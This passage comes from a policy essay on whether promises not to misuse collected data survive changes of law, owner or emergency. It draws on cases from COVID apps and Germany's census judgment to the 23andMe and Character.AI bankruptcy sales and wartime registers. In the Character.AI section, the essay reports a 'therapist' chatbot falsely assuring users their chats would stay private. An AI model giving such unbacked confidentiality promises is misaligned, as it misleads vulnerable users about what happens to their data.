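The health minister declared on 16 August 2022 that Australia no longer needed the app, and officials had deleted the data by 12 October. The protections expired in November because the Act provided for their repeal 90 days after the declaration. The promise lasted about two and a half years and stayed in force until after the data was deleted.

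However, few people would have gained much by breaking it. The app had 7.9 million registrations, but users uploaded their contact records only 792 times, or about once for every 10,000 registrations, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023). The app found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed, according to the health minister, Butler, in *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted*. Butler was criticising his predecessors, but the department's count of uploads also suggests that the app found few contacts. A central database with so few records was of little use to detectives, so they would have been much less tempted to break the law than they would have been in Singapore.

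### Germany: a ban that the police got around

Luca was a privately run app that replaced paper guest lists in many German restaurants and bars in 2021. It stored guests' names and telephone numbers in encrypted form, and they could be read only if both the venue and a public health office cooperated. Germany's Infection Protection Act allowed health offices to use such guest data for contact tracing and banned any other use.

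In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses after a man fell while leaving a restaurant and later died. At their request, the local health office got the restaurant to release its data from the Luca contact-tracing app as if a guest had been infected. The police then contacted 21 people who had been there. After the broadcaster SWR reported this in January 2022, the prosecutors admitted they had lacked a sufficient legal basis for using the data.

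Both the law and the encryption failed because the health office cooperated. The encryption could stop the app's operator from reading the lists, but it could not detect an invented infection. The ban also gave no one outside the investigation a chance to object before the police had the names. In Australia, an official who granted such a request would have risked prison.

The law affected what happened afterwards. Singapore's ministers could defend police access as legal and then regulate it, whereas the Mainz prosecutors had to admit a mistake. The German promise was known to have been broken, but it had no official exception, and the same rule still applied to the next request.

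### What the three apps can and cannot show

| | TraceTogether | COVIDSafe | Luca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original protection | Ministers' assurances | A ministerial order, then a dedicated statute | A rule in the general epidemic law |
| What it recorded | Who was near whom | Who was near whom | Who visited which venue |
| Scale | 4.9 million people by April 2021 | 7.9 million registrations, 792 uploads | Many restaurants and bars |
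| Known police use | One murder case, legal under an older law | None | One investigation, without a sufficient legal basis |

The comparison fits the idea that a specific law with penalties protects data better than a minister's word, but three cases cannot prove it. The police in the three countries have different habits and overseers. Nearly everyone in Singapore had TraceTogether, so its data could help in almost any inquiry, while the Australian database was almost empty. Luca recorded who was at a particular place and when, which is what police want when they look for witnesses, so they might have sought its data under any law.

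The Australian law and the lack of police use may both result from the same political attitude, since a government willing to threaten its own officials with five years in prison probably has little wish to let the police use the data. The chances of discovery also differed. The Singapore case became public through a question in parliament and the German one through journalists, and similar requests elsewhere may have stayed secret.

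The change within Singapore avoids some of these problems, because the police, the app and most of the users stayed the same. Before February 2021 the police could demand TraceTogether data for any crime, and afterwards only for serious ones. They initially had this access because an older statute applied by default. Together, the cases suggest that the outcome depended on whether the new rule overrode the old one.

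### The German toll law

Germany's motorway toll for lorries provides a much longer test. To charge it, the operator, Toll Collect, has to know which lorry drove where, and the records would be useful to the police. The toll legislation allows the data to be used only for the toll, and forbids handing them over, using them or seizing them under any other law. Singapore's police obtained their data through another law, which the German legislation rules out in advance.

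In the toll's early years, the federal interior minister told the news agency dpa that his ministry was drafting a bill to lift the restriction. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union objected in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that the Bundestag, the German parliament, had agreed to the system only on condition that the restriction applied. If that is right, the restriction was part of a bargain, and lifting it would have let the government keep the system while taking back what it had offered in return.

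The case for police access was strongest after a murder. In *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, Humanistische Union discussed the killing of Anna, in which the police knew only that the murderer might be a lorry driver. The group argued that a search would expose hundreds or even thousands of uninvolved drivers and hauliers. That intrusion is modest beside a murder, and a relative of the victim would hardly accept it as a reason to keep the records closed. The group's better argument was that parliament has to decide on access for all future cases, even though each individual case is terrible. Kydland and Prescott likewise defend rules because decisions that each look right can add up to a policy that nobody would have agreed to at the start.

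The ban appears to have still been in force in mid-2026. In November 2025 a Bundestag committee approved changes to the toll law that extended an exemption for electric lorries and let drivers pay by phone app. The committee's report mentions no police access among the changes (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses*, 2025). In July 2026 a hauliers' association was still lobbying to open the toll data for checks on cabotage, the carrying of domestic loads by foreign lorries, so the data were presumably still closed to such checks (BGL, *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße*, 2026).

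This request also suggests that functional entrenchment may be unreliable. The hauliers' association wants an exception that would mainly expose its members' foreign competitors, even though the ban protects hauliers' movements and they would be expected to defend it. Cabotage checks are a much smaller matter than murder, but they could become the first exception because an organised group supports them.

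The toll ban is an ordinary statute that a majority in the Bundestag could repeal, just as Congress suspended census confidentiality in 1942. Legal force alone cannot explain the ban's long survival. The wording probably helped, because anyone who wanted the data had to propose a change in public and defend it. In Singapore, by contrast, the burden of seeking a change fell on people who wanted to keep the data from the police, and most of them did not know there was anything to object to.

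### The census judgment of 1983

Germany also has a protection that the Bundestag cannot remove by an ordinary vote. In 1982 the Bundestag unanimously passed a law for a national census the following spring. The law let local authorities use people's answers to correct the population registers, in which residents must record their address. It also let officials pass some individual data to other authorities. Many people planned to boycott the census, and others complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which suspended it two weeks before it was due to begin.

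In its judgment of 15 December 1983, the court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. Under this right, individuals may in principle decide who learns and uses their personal data. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may stop exercising their freedoms, for example by staying away from a political meeting. It added that with computers, no item of personal data was trivial any longer, because its importance depends on what someone can combine it with.

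The court allowed the government to count people and ask most of the questions, but it struck down the comparison with the registers and the transfers of individual data to other authorities. The law had already forbidden officials to use what they learned from the comparison against the person concerned, but the court considered this insufficient. In its view, people could not foresee what would happen to their answers if the same forms served both statistics and administration. The census eventually took place in 1987, under a new law that left out the comparison.

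A promise with this kind of backing is much harder to withdraw than the toll ban. Amending the German constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and no amendment can affect the principle of human dignity, on which the right partly rests. The court could still interpret the right more narrowly, though in 1983 it overruled a unanimous parliament.

The right is also less absolute than the toll ban. The court allowed restrictions that serve an overriding public interest, provided that a law states their purpose clearly and they go no further than necessary. The Bundestag could therefore probably let police use the toll records in murder inquiries if it drafted the law carefully. The constitution would rule out a vague or sweeping change, but parliament still decides whether to keep the police out altogether.

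Constitutional rights also need someone to enforce them. In 1983 the complainants knew about the census months in advance and could ask the court to stop it. The guests in Mainz had the same right almost 38 years later, but they could not ask a court to stop a data transfer they had not heard about.

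## Does it matter who holds the data or the technology?

The German state has both held the toll records and kept the ban on misusing them for two decades. Other collections change hands when a company sells its database or goes bankrupt, or when an army overthrows the government that keeps a population register. The promise then depends on a new holder who may never have made it. An outside body with the power to enforce a promise can keep it in force after a sale, as the European Commission has done so far with Fitbit users' health data. American bankruptcy law offers weaker protection, and a promise offers none against an invading army.

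### DeepMind after its sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms of the sale ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. The companies have not published those terms, so outsiders cannot tell how long the restriction was meant to last or what counted as DeepMind's technology.

The second question became harder to answer in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The combined laboratory develops the Gemini models. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the blog post Google published when it dropped its promise on weapons, and in December 2025 the Pentagon made Gemini available on its platform GenAI.mil. Either the restriction had ended by then or it did not cover the merged laboratory's models. DeepMind's founders were the people best placed to insist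 on it, but those who stayed had become employees of the company it restricted.

From 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. Press reports about the arrangement caused alarm in 2016, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, responded publicly that patient data would never be linked or associated with Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google itself, and the move took effect in September 2019. The panel of outside reviewers that DeepMind had appointed to examine its health work ended.

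Critics called this a broken promise. Google replied that the hospitals still controlled the records, and nobody has shown that Google linked them to its users' accounts. If patients mainly feared that their illnesses would end up in an advertising profile, the promise seems to have held. But Streams became a Google product when its team moved, so on a literal reading the promise was broken that day, even if no one combined any data.

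### A promise the European Commission can enforce

Fitbit makes wristbands and watches that record health data such as heart rate. When Google proposed to buy the company, it promised not to use Fitbit health data for advertising, and later offered to make this promise legally binding in Europe, as Google's *An update on Fitbit* explains. The European Commission made that commitment a condition when it approved the purchase on 17 December 2020.

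Under the terms in the European Commission's *Mergers* (2020), Google may not use health and wellness data from Fitbit devices for its advertising business, and must keep that data technically separate from any data it does use for advertising. The commitment lasts ten years, and the Commission may extend it by up to ten more. A trustee with access to Google's records, staff and facilities checks that Google complies. The Commission approved ING Bank's London branch as trustee in January 2021 (European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*).

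The Commission wanted to protect competition and said that privacy was outside the scope of merger control. It feared that Fitbit's data would make Google's advertising business even harder for rivals to match. This focus on competition may help users by giving them allies that DeepMind's patients lacked, because rival advertising companies stand to lose money if Google breaks its promise, and third parties can use a fast-track procedure to settle disputes.

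Google has since absorbed much of Fitbit. Users had until 19 May 2026 to move to a Google account, a deadline the company had postponed twice (heise online's *Google postpones Google account requirement for Fitbit users again*). The Fitbit app became Google Health the same month. Google's *A new era for your wellness* says the company still keeps its advertising commitment. There is no known breach, although the trustee reports to the Commission rather than to the public.

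The commitment covers only users in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, so Americans have only Google's promise. The commitment also hasn't yet lasted as long as Google's promise on weapons did. Unless the Commission extends it, it will expire around the start of 2031, when heart-rate data that Fitbit recorded years earlier may still be stored. European data protection law would then still require explicit consent for most uses of health data. Unlike Suleyman's "never", the end date at least tells users how long they can rely on the promise.

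### What bankruptcy law does with a privacy promise

In 2000 the failing American toy retailer Toysmart offered its customer list for sale, although it had promised never to share customers' information. Congress responded in 2005 by amending section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which governs sales of a bankrupt company's property. The new rule applies if the company's privacy policy forbids giving personal information to outsiders and is in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the information in only two situations:

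- The sale is consistent with the policy.
- A court approves the sale after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises it. The court must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown that the sale would break another law.

If a bankrupt company has promised never to sell its data, the promise leads to a review of the sale, but the court may still approve it. In his ruling on 23andMe, which analyses customers' DNA from saliva samples, Judge Brian Walsh wrote that Congress meant to allow bankrupt companies "possibly to contravene privacy policies that prove inconvenient" (*In re 23andMe Holding Co*, U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri).

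23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, two years after hackers obtained data on about seven million customers. TTAM, a non-profit that co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the company, made the highest bid, $305 million. More than 30 states objected at first, and five still opposed the sale when bankruptcy judge Brian Walsh approved it. *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs*, in Cybersecurity Law Report, dates the approval to 27 June.

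In earlier versions of its privacy statement, 23andMe told customers that it did not sell individual-level information without explicit consent. But in every version since 2007, it had also warned them that a buyer of the business might acquire their data. A separate notice for Californians included the sentence "we do not sell your Personal Information" in bold type until the company removed it in December 2022.

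The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, argued that the court should consider everything the company had told customers, including the terms in force when each of them signed up. Walsh held that only the formal policy on the day of filing counts. His rule is workable, since a judge has to decide quickly whether a case needs an ombudsman. But it also lets a company delete an awkward promise shortly before it files, which legal scholar Christopher Bradley calls "an invitation for mischief". Walsh answered that other laws still limit the mischief, and he rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive privacy policy frees a bankrupt seller from state law.

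The five states' laws required customers' express consent before a DNA-testing company transferred their data. Under the deal, 23andMe would move the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh read the laws as allowing a transfer within a company when the aim is to continue the business. The sale of the subsidiary did not require consent either. OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) quotes him as saying the deal sold customer data "only in a technical sense".

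A promise not to transfer data does not cover a change in who owns the company that holds it. Richards had recommended asking every customer for consent, but Walsh thought this would make the parties switch to a plan under which TTAM would take over 23andMe itself. No data would move, so the parties would not need consent. The switch would cost around $20 million, and TTAM's extra privacy commitments would lapse.

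Customers could protect themselves by deleting their accounts, and about 1.9 million, roughly one in eight, did so between the filing and the hearing. When California tried to delay the sale, Walsh pointed out that its residents could still delete theirs (Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025)). He had acknowledged that some customers could not, because they had died or lost their login details. California dropped its appeal that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025).

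The buyer adopted 23andMe's policy, including the right to delete, and promised not to share personal information with insurers. It now operates as 23andMe Research Institute (Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026)). It did not inherit all of the old company's liabilities. In July 2026, Walsh barred California from seeking damages from it over the 2023 breach (Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026)). Customers harmed by the breach had to seek compensation from the bankruptcy fund.

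### Character.AI and a buyer nobody knew

Character.AI, which runs a service where people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). Those assets included the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

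Forty-two attorneys general objected in November to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) quotes the company's policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" because other passages suggested that the company could sell at least some chats.

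Some of the clearest assurances came from the chatbots. When consumer groups tested a "therapist" character, it told them that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me. That's a promise". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes this reply from the states' filing. On Owens's view this was not a promise, because nobody at the company meant to make one, but on Atiyah's view it might be, if a distressed user could reasonably take the words as the company's own. The company could answer that it presents its characters as fiction, but that is a weak defence when a child has asked whether a conversation is private.

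The first disclosed bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed one day before Character.AI selected it. The company later revealed that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the two sides signed a contract on 16 November under which Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about user consent and age checks will expire when the sale closes, and the buyer accepts no privacy or safety duties after that. The table compares these terms with the 23andMe sale.

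| | 23andMe | Character.AI, contract of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Non-profit led by the co-founder | New company backed by an investment firm |
| Price | $305 million | $10 million, before the auction |
| Old privacy policy binds the buyer | Yes | No |
| Buyer must honour requests to delete | Yes | No |
| Liability for past harm to users | Walsh blocked California's claim over the breach | Contract requires an order shielding the buyer |

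The court ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a state press release cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) presents the deal as the sale of a working service, with chats transferred so that users can keep their accounts. Under-18s' accounts and data will not be transferred, which meets one of the states' main demands but cannot protect children who gave a false age. The announcement describes the buyer as "committed" to high privacy standards, but users can enforce that only if the final contract or the court's order requires it. The court scheduled its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026.

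Insolvency weakens promises even when everyone involved is honest. If breaking a promise would lose a company a share *r* of its future business, worth *V*, its reputation gives it *rV* of reason to keep its word. If *r* is a tenth, that is $100 million for a company with $1 billion of future business, but only $1 million once that business has shrunk to $10 million. The data may still sell for a good price. A buyer who means to run the service needs customers again, so *V* recovers, whereas a data broker has no such customers to lose. This is a sound reason for courts to prefer buyers who will continue the business. It supports Walsh's decision on 23andMe, but it supports the Character.AI sale only if the buyer does what the announcement says.

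### GEDmatch under pressure from the police

A data holder can also allow new uses without being sold. GEDmatch is a website where people upload DNA results from testing companies to look for relatives. Two amateur genealogists founded it and warned in its early terms that they could not rule out other uses. In April 2018 California police arrested a man they suspected of being the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer and rapist. They had found him through distant relatives whose DNA results were on the site.

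In May 2018 GEDmatch limited police searches of its profiles to solving murders and sexual assaults and identifying the dead. Within a year its co-founder Curtis Rogers made an exception for Utah police investigating a brutal attack on an elderly woman in a church, which was not one of the permitted crimes. Users protested, and in May 2019 GEDmatch closed every profile to police searches unless its owner opted in, but it also expanded the crimes police could investigate with it.

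The first exception to this stricter rule came within about two months, when a Florida judge signed a warrant letting a detective search GEDmatch's whole database, including people who had not opted in. GEDmatch complied within a day. Ancestry, a much larger company, soon received a warrant for its own database, contested it and gave the police nothing. One comparison proves little, but a company with a legal department has the means to contest a request that a small website will probably grant.

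In December 2019 Rogers sold GEDmatch to Verogen, which makes DNA-sequencing equipment for forensic laboratories. Verogen kept police searches opt-in and said it would fight warrants to search the other profiles. But Verogen's main customers wanted to search the data, so the new owner had less in common with the site's users than Rogers had. In July 2020 hackers changed the settings so that every profile was open to police searches for about three hours.

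### When a new regime takes the records

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept unusually complete population registers for ordinary administration, and these included each resident's religion. After Germany invaded in May 1940, the occupiers took control of both the officials and the files. A decree of January 1941 ordered Jews to register, and officials could check compliance against the existing registers.

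The Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, compared with around 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. The use of the registers is well documented, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed to this difference, because the Netherlands also had a harsher occupation than its neighbours, few escape routes and a compliant civil service.

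In Afghanistan, the United States and the government it supported collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from soldiers, officials, detainees and ordinary civilians. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured some of the portable scanners. Many reports warned that the Taliban would use them to hunt down people who had worked with the Americans.

The Taliban's capture of biometric devices put people in danger, but the evidence of what followed is mixed. Although the main American database was outside Afghanistan, the captured devices could have held usable records. Researchers at the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, later bought used military scanners online and found the names, photographs and biometrics of 2,632 people on one of them. The Afghan government's payroll system, with details of about half a million soldiers and police, was probably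 a greater risk. Human Rights Watch published accounts in 2022 from Afghans who said the Taliban had scanned them. The United Nations has documented more than 200 killings of former officials and soldiers, but the Taliban could have found many of them through neighbours or paper files. Nobody has shown publicly how many victims the Taliban identified with captured biometrics.

In both countries, a law against misuse would have restrained the old government but not the new one. A constitutional right would not restrain a conqueror any more than a statute would, although the table of forms at the start of this subject ranks the constitutional right higher.

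### Does it help if the holder needs the promise?

Some organizations lose something at once if they break a promise. A statistical office that passes answers to the police will get fewer honest answers at the next census. The office can foresee that loss, but a detective who wants one file doesn't suffer it. The same reasoning explains why UIDAI went to court in 2014 to keep Aadhaar fingerprints from investigators, and why GEDmatch introduced its opt-in when users complained.

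An institution's interest in keeping public trust protects a promise only while the people in charge share that interest. The US Census Bureau defended confidentiality under one wartime director and worked against it under the next. GEDmatch's owners depended on genealogists until they sold the site to a company that depended on forensic laboratories. An insolvent company has little reason to protect trust because it has few future customers to lose. Concern for trust can also tempt an institution to conceal a breach, since people won't be put off by a breach they don't know about.

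An institution may also care more about its system than about the people in it. Jacob Lentz, the official in charge of the Dutch registers, had long wanted a compulsory identity card, which the Dutch government rejected shortly before the invasion. Under the occupation he designed one that was extremely hard to forge, and his professional pride thus helped the Germans. An institution's interest in keeping its records closed protects the people in them, but an interest in keeping the records complete can work against that protection.

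Google, by contrast, has a reason to break its Fitbit commitment, since health information would be valuable to its advertising business, yet there is no known breach. An outside monitor can therefore make up for a holder's lack of interest in keeping a promise. AI developers use trusts and charters to try to build that interest into the company itself.

### Deleting data or promising not to use it

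A promise binds whoever made it and perhaps whoever agrees to take it over. Deleting the data keeps it from anyone who might otherwise get it later, including a creditor, a hacker or an army. Toysmart's case ended this way in 2001, when a Disney subsidiary that owned most of the company paid $50,000 to have the customer list destroyed, which gave the creditors some money and ensured that the promise could not be broken.

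Keeping data out of a sale is a weaker protection than deleting it. In its announcement, Character.AI rules out transferring under-18s' accounts to the buyer but doesn't commit to deleting them, so the old company may still hold them after the sale.

Deletion also has limits. It prevents good uses of data as well as bad ones, so 23andMe customers who delete their data also give up what it might have contributed to medicine. It does not remove copies that others have already made. Someone who leaves a DNA database can still be identified through a cousin who stays. Deleting chats does not remove what an AI model learned from them, and Character.AI is selling its models too. Jones wants the court to establish how the company built those models before allowing anyone to buy them.

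Deletion also has to happen in time. The Dutch army surrendered within five days of the invasion, and the registers survived intact. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam register, but destroyed only about 15 percent of its records. The Germans executed most of the attackers. In April 1944, at the request of the resistance, British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that housed the central register and killed about 60 people, most of whom worked there.

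## What do wars, attacks and other emergencies do to these promises?

An occupying army can use the registers it captures without anyone's permission. In most emergencies, though, the government that made a promise is still in office and must decide whether to suspend it. Governments have often decided within weeks. Congress suspended US census confidentiality less than four months after Pearl Harbor, and the old rule returned in 1947. Other exceptions outlasted the emergency. Britain's wartime identity card started with three uses, and most of its eventual uses were added later.

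### The ratchet hypothesis

In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to a summary of his argument by Econlib, an economics website, the government gave up much of its added power after each crisis but never all of it. Higgs called this a ratchet effect, after the mechanism that lets a wheel turn one way but not back. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, he divides the process into phases and says that opportunists inside and outside government play a distinctive part in each. J. C. Capt fits this description because he used the attack on Pearl Harbor to revive a stalled bill on census answers.

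For a non-use promise, let *U*₀ be the number of uses the rules allow before an emergency, *U*₁ the number at its height and *U*₂ the number afterwards. The hypothesis predicts that *U*₀ < *U*₂ < *U*₁. *U*₂ would equal *U*₀ if the promise were restored in full, and *U*₁ if nobody withdrew the emergency exception.

Higgs complains in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that economists tested his ratchet hypothesis only against government spending, or rejected it because it did not fit every country and period. In another Independent Institute text, he argues that living under expanded government powers changes how people respond to the next crisis. If so, a promise could be restored in law and still be easier to suspend the next time.

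A reader on Econlib (2014) objected that government returns to its long-run trend after a war unless something else, such as the monetary system, has changed. Higgs replied that the discussion had little to do with what he had claimed. The objection still matters for promises, because a use that appears after a crisis might have appeared without it.

### Sweden's newborn blood samples

Since 1975 a laboratory in Stockholm has kept blood samples from babies born across Sweden. Staff test the blood for rare inherited diseases, including phenylketonuria (PKU), and store what is left in the PKU biobank. Each sample is four drops of blood dried on filter paper. Staff can find a sample only by first looking up the person's details in a separate archive, according to *Användning av PKU-biobanken för identifiering av avlidna*, a report by the Swedish parliament's social affairs committee. Unlike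 a police DNA database, the biobank holds no DNA profiles that a computer can search.

A Swedish law passed in 2002 allowed samples taken from newborns to be used only for medical purposes: screening, diagnosing other diseases in individual children, epidemiology, checking the quality of care, and clinical research. In September 2003 a man stabbed the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, in a Stockholm department store, and she died the next day. Once the police had a suspect, they obtained his newborn sample and matched its DNA to traces on the knife.

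The biobank was 28 years old by then, but the statute restricting it had been in force for less than a year. According to Library of Congress (2020), the police can use the biobank to confirm or rule out a suspect if they get a court order, which requires reasonable grounds for suspicion. This power comes from Sweden's general code of judicial procedure. The biobank law thus had the same gap as the assurances that Singapore's ministers gave about TraceTogether.

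The police exception has stayed narrow. After a double murder in Linköping in 2004, investigators could not use the biobank because they had no primary suspect, although it held a sample from the man they suspected by 2020. *Legislation for forensic investigative genetic genealogy in Sweden* describes a later law that lets Swedish police search genealogy databases in cases of murder and aggravated rape, if a prosecutor agrees and less invasive methods would not work.

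The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed many Swedes in South-East Asia. Decay made the bodies hard to recognise, children were less likely than adults to have dental records, and the affected countries did not normally release a body until someone had identified it. The biobank could have supplied DNA for comparison, but the 2002 law did not allow it.

Representatives of every party in parliament discussed the problem on 4 and 5 January 2005. On 7 January the committee proposed an amendment and got an opinion on it from the Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges that reviews bills. The amendment took effect on 10 January, 15 days after the disaster. It allowed the use of newborn samples without consent to identify the dead after any event that killed many people. Only the National Police Board and the National Board of Forensic Medicine could request this. The amendment expired on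 30 June 2006.

The Council on Legislation called the preparation unsatisfactory. Nobody had established how many samples the authorities would need, how soon, or whether they could get DNA for comparison another way. The committee accepted that laws should normally go through the usual consultation, but thought the need was too great to wait.

Sweden later brought back a wider version of the exception. Biobank Sweden's *Biobank Act (2023:38)* (2023) translates the law that replaced the 2002 statute. Since 1 July 2023 the police and the forensic board have been able to demand a newborn sample to identify any dead person, if they have "special reasons". The person no longer has to have died in a mass disaster, and the authorities still don't need consent.

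### Would the donors have agreed?

The committee argued that the samples would serve the people who had died and their families, rather than a general public interest. It saw no reason to expect objections from those who had agreed to the storage. This is a strong argument, because parents who let a laboratory keep their child's blood for medical purposes would hardly feel betrayed if that blood helped to bring the child's body home.

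But the biobank law already had a way to find out what people wanted. Its usual rule for a new purpose was to ask whoever had given consent or, if that person had died, to inform the closest relatives and give them time to object. The amendment could have kept this rule. Nearly all relatives searching for a body would have agreed, so asking them would have taken some time but prevented few identifications. The committee dropped the rule because identification would be simpler without it.

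If the public's likely approval were enough to justify a new use of the samples, it would also justify far more than naming the dead. Stiftelsen för strategisk forskning, a Swedish research foundation, reports a survey in which people widely accepted the use of DNA by health services and the police, but almost nobody accepted its use by insurance companies. Most Swedes would presumably also have approved of using the samples to catch Lindh's killer, and on that basis the police could have had every sample in the biobank.

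A more useful test is whether a use can hurt the person who gave the sample. President Taft promised in 1910 that answering the census could not harm anyone, and using samples to identify the tsunami dead comes close to meeting that standard. The main risk, which the committee wanted to prevent, was that officials might reveal a diagnosis from the screening. In the Lindh case, by contrast, the police used a man's sample as evidence against him.

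A rule against harming donors also protects any donor who commits murder, which makes the rule hard to defend after a murder. The main argument for it is that parents who distrust the police may refuse newborn screening, which is voluntary, and doctors may then miss a disease they could have treated.

### American education surveys and the USA PATRIOT Act

The US government's National Center for Education Statistics collects data on pupils, their families and their schools. Until 2001 the law let it use identifiable answers only for statistics. On 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, whose section 508 opened those answers to terrorism investigations.

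Under the section, the Attorney General can ask a judge to order the release of records relevant to a terrorism case. NCES explains that the order is *ex parte*, meaning the judge hears only the government's side. Investigators may then keep the records, share them for official purposes and use them as evidence at trial, according to the section's text on the NCES website. The section applied to everything the agency already held, so, like the wartime census law, it covered people who had answered under the old promise.

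Seltzer and Anderson found in *NCES and the Patriot Act* that officials were discussing the proposal by 17 September, when a government statistics office first tried to block or limit it. Three days later, the Justice Department sent Congress a draft that misnamed the law it was meant to override. The first House bill left the proposal out, but the Senate's version included it, and the House accepted the Senate's text on 12 October.

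Section 508 was a small part of a very long Act and attracted much less attention than the census bill had in 1941. Only two of the ten people who made statements at a Senate hearing on 4 October mentioned the proposal. Even Seltzer and Anderson learned of the section only a month after it became law.

Many of the people who answered the surveys had even less chance of knowing. NCES first mentioned section 508 on its website on 12 April 2002, five and a half months after the change. In March, new surveys with out-of-date assurances were still going through the government's approval process. One survey, run jointly with a health statistics agency, had carried a warning since January because that agency had asked for it.

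NCES had received no requests under section 508 by 25 June 2002, and it is unclear whether investigators have used the section since. Congress kept the exception in the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002, which again limited identifiable answers to statistical purposes "except in the case of terrorism", in the words of an NCES summary. The exception is still in the US Code.

For years this exception mattered less because NCES could also promise confidentiality under another law, CIPSEA, which has no such exception. In April 2025 the agency dropped CIPSEA from its assurances for the 2026 national tests in mathematics and reading, citing staffing changes. Turbes (2025) quotes the notice in *Shift from CIPSEA to ESRA for 2026 NAEP?*, and statisticians who replied suggested that too few of the people running the tests were now sworn in under CIPSEA. The change left pupils with only the promise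 that Congress had weakened in 2001, so an exception that had gone unused could matter more than two decades later.

### Britain's wartime identity card

In Britain, war led the government to create an identity card system, which it promised to keep limited and temporary. On 29 September 1939, less than four weeks after the country entered the war, the government set up a National Register of about 40 million people and began issuing identity cards. *Identity cards in Britain*, by the historian Agar, lists three stated purposes: national service, national security and rationing. The register was to last only for "the duration of the present emergency".

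An earlier identity card had failed during the First World War, when ministers lost interest and people mislaid their cards. Sylvanus Vivian, the official who designed the second system, concluded that a card had to draw "parasitic vitality" from institutions people already used. Under his scheme, people had to show their identity card to renew their ration book. This kept the cards in use during the Second World War and gave people a reason to keep them afterwards.

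By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the register. People showed their cards to open savings accounts and collect parcels, and the police asked for them in routine inquiries. Officials were supposed to make special disclosures from the register only for serious crime or national security, but they often granted lesser requests. These uses went far beyond what the government had told people the register was for, but the 1939 Act had not explicitly ruled them out, so they did not break a non-use promise as clearly as the Swedish and American exceptions did.

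The Act was supposed to expire when the government formally declared the emergency over. In July 1951 Lord Reading told the House of Lords that the government had used an identical clause to end another wartime Act nine months earlier. According to Hansard (1951), the official record of Parliament, he said ministers were keeping identity cards for "administrative convenience". The government answered that the cards helped to run the new National Health Service (NHS) and family allowances, and spared people paperwork when they withdrew savings. Reading asked whether any government would have dared to introduce identity cards for the NHS if they had not already existed, and it is hard to believe that one would have. His question is a good test of whether an emergency measure has acquired a new purpose.

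By then the courts had heard a challenge to the cards. On 7 December 1950 a policeman, Harold Muckle, stopped Harry Willcock, the manager of a dry-cleaning firm, in north London and asked for his card. Willcock refused to show it, according to The Independent. Magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment, and he appealed, arguing that the emergency had passed. He lost on 26 June 1951 because the government had never issued the order that would have ended the Act, according to a summary of *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*.

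The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, nevertheless criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, saying that using wartime laws in this way "tends to turn law-abiding subjects into lawbreakers". Within a week London's police had orders to demand cards only when absolutely necessary, for example if they suspected a serious crime (minister's answer, Hansard). The prime minister, Clement Attlee, told the Commons only that his government already kept emergency laws under review (Hansard).

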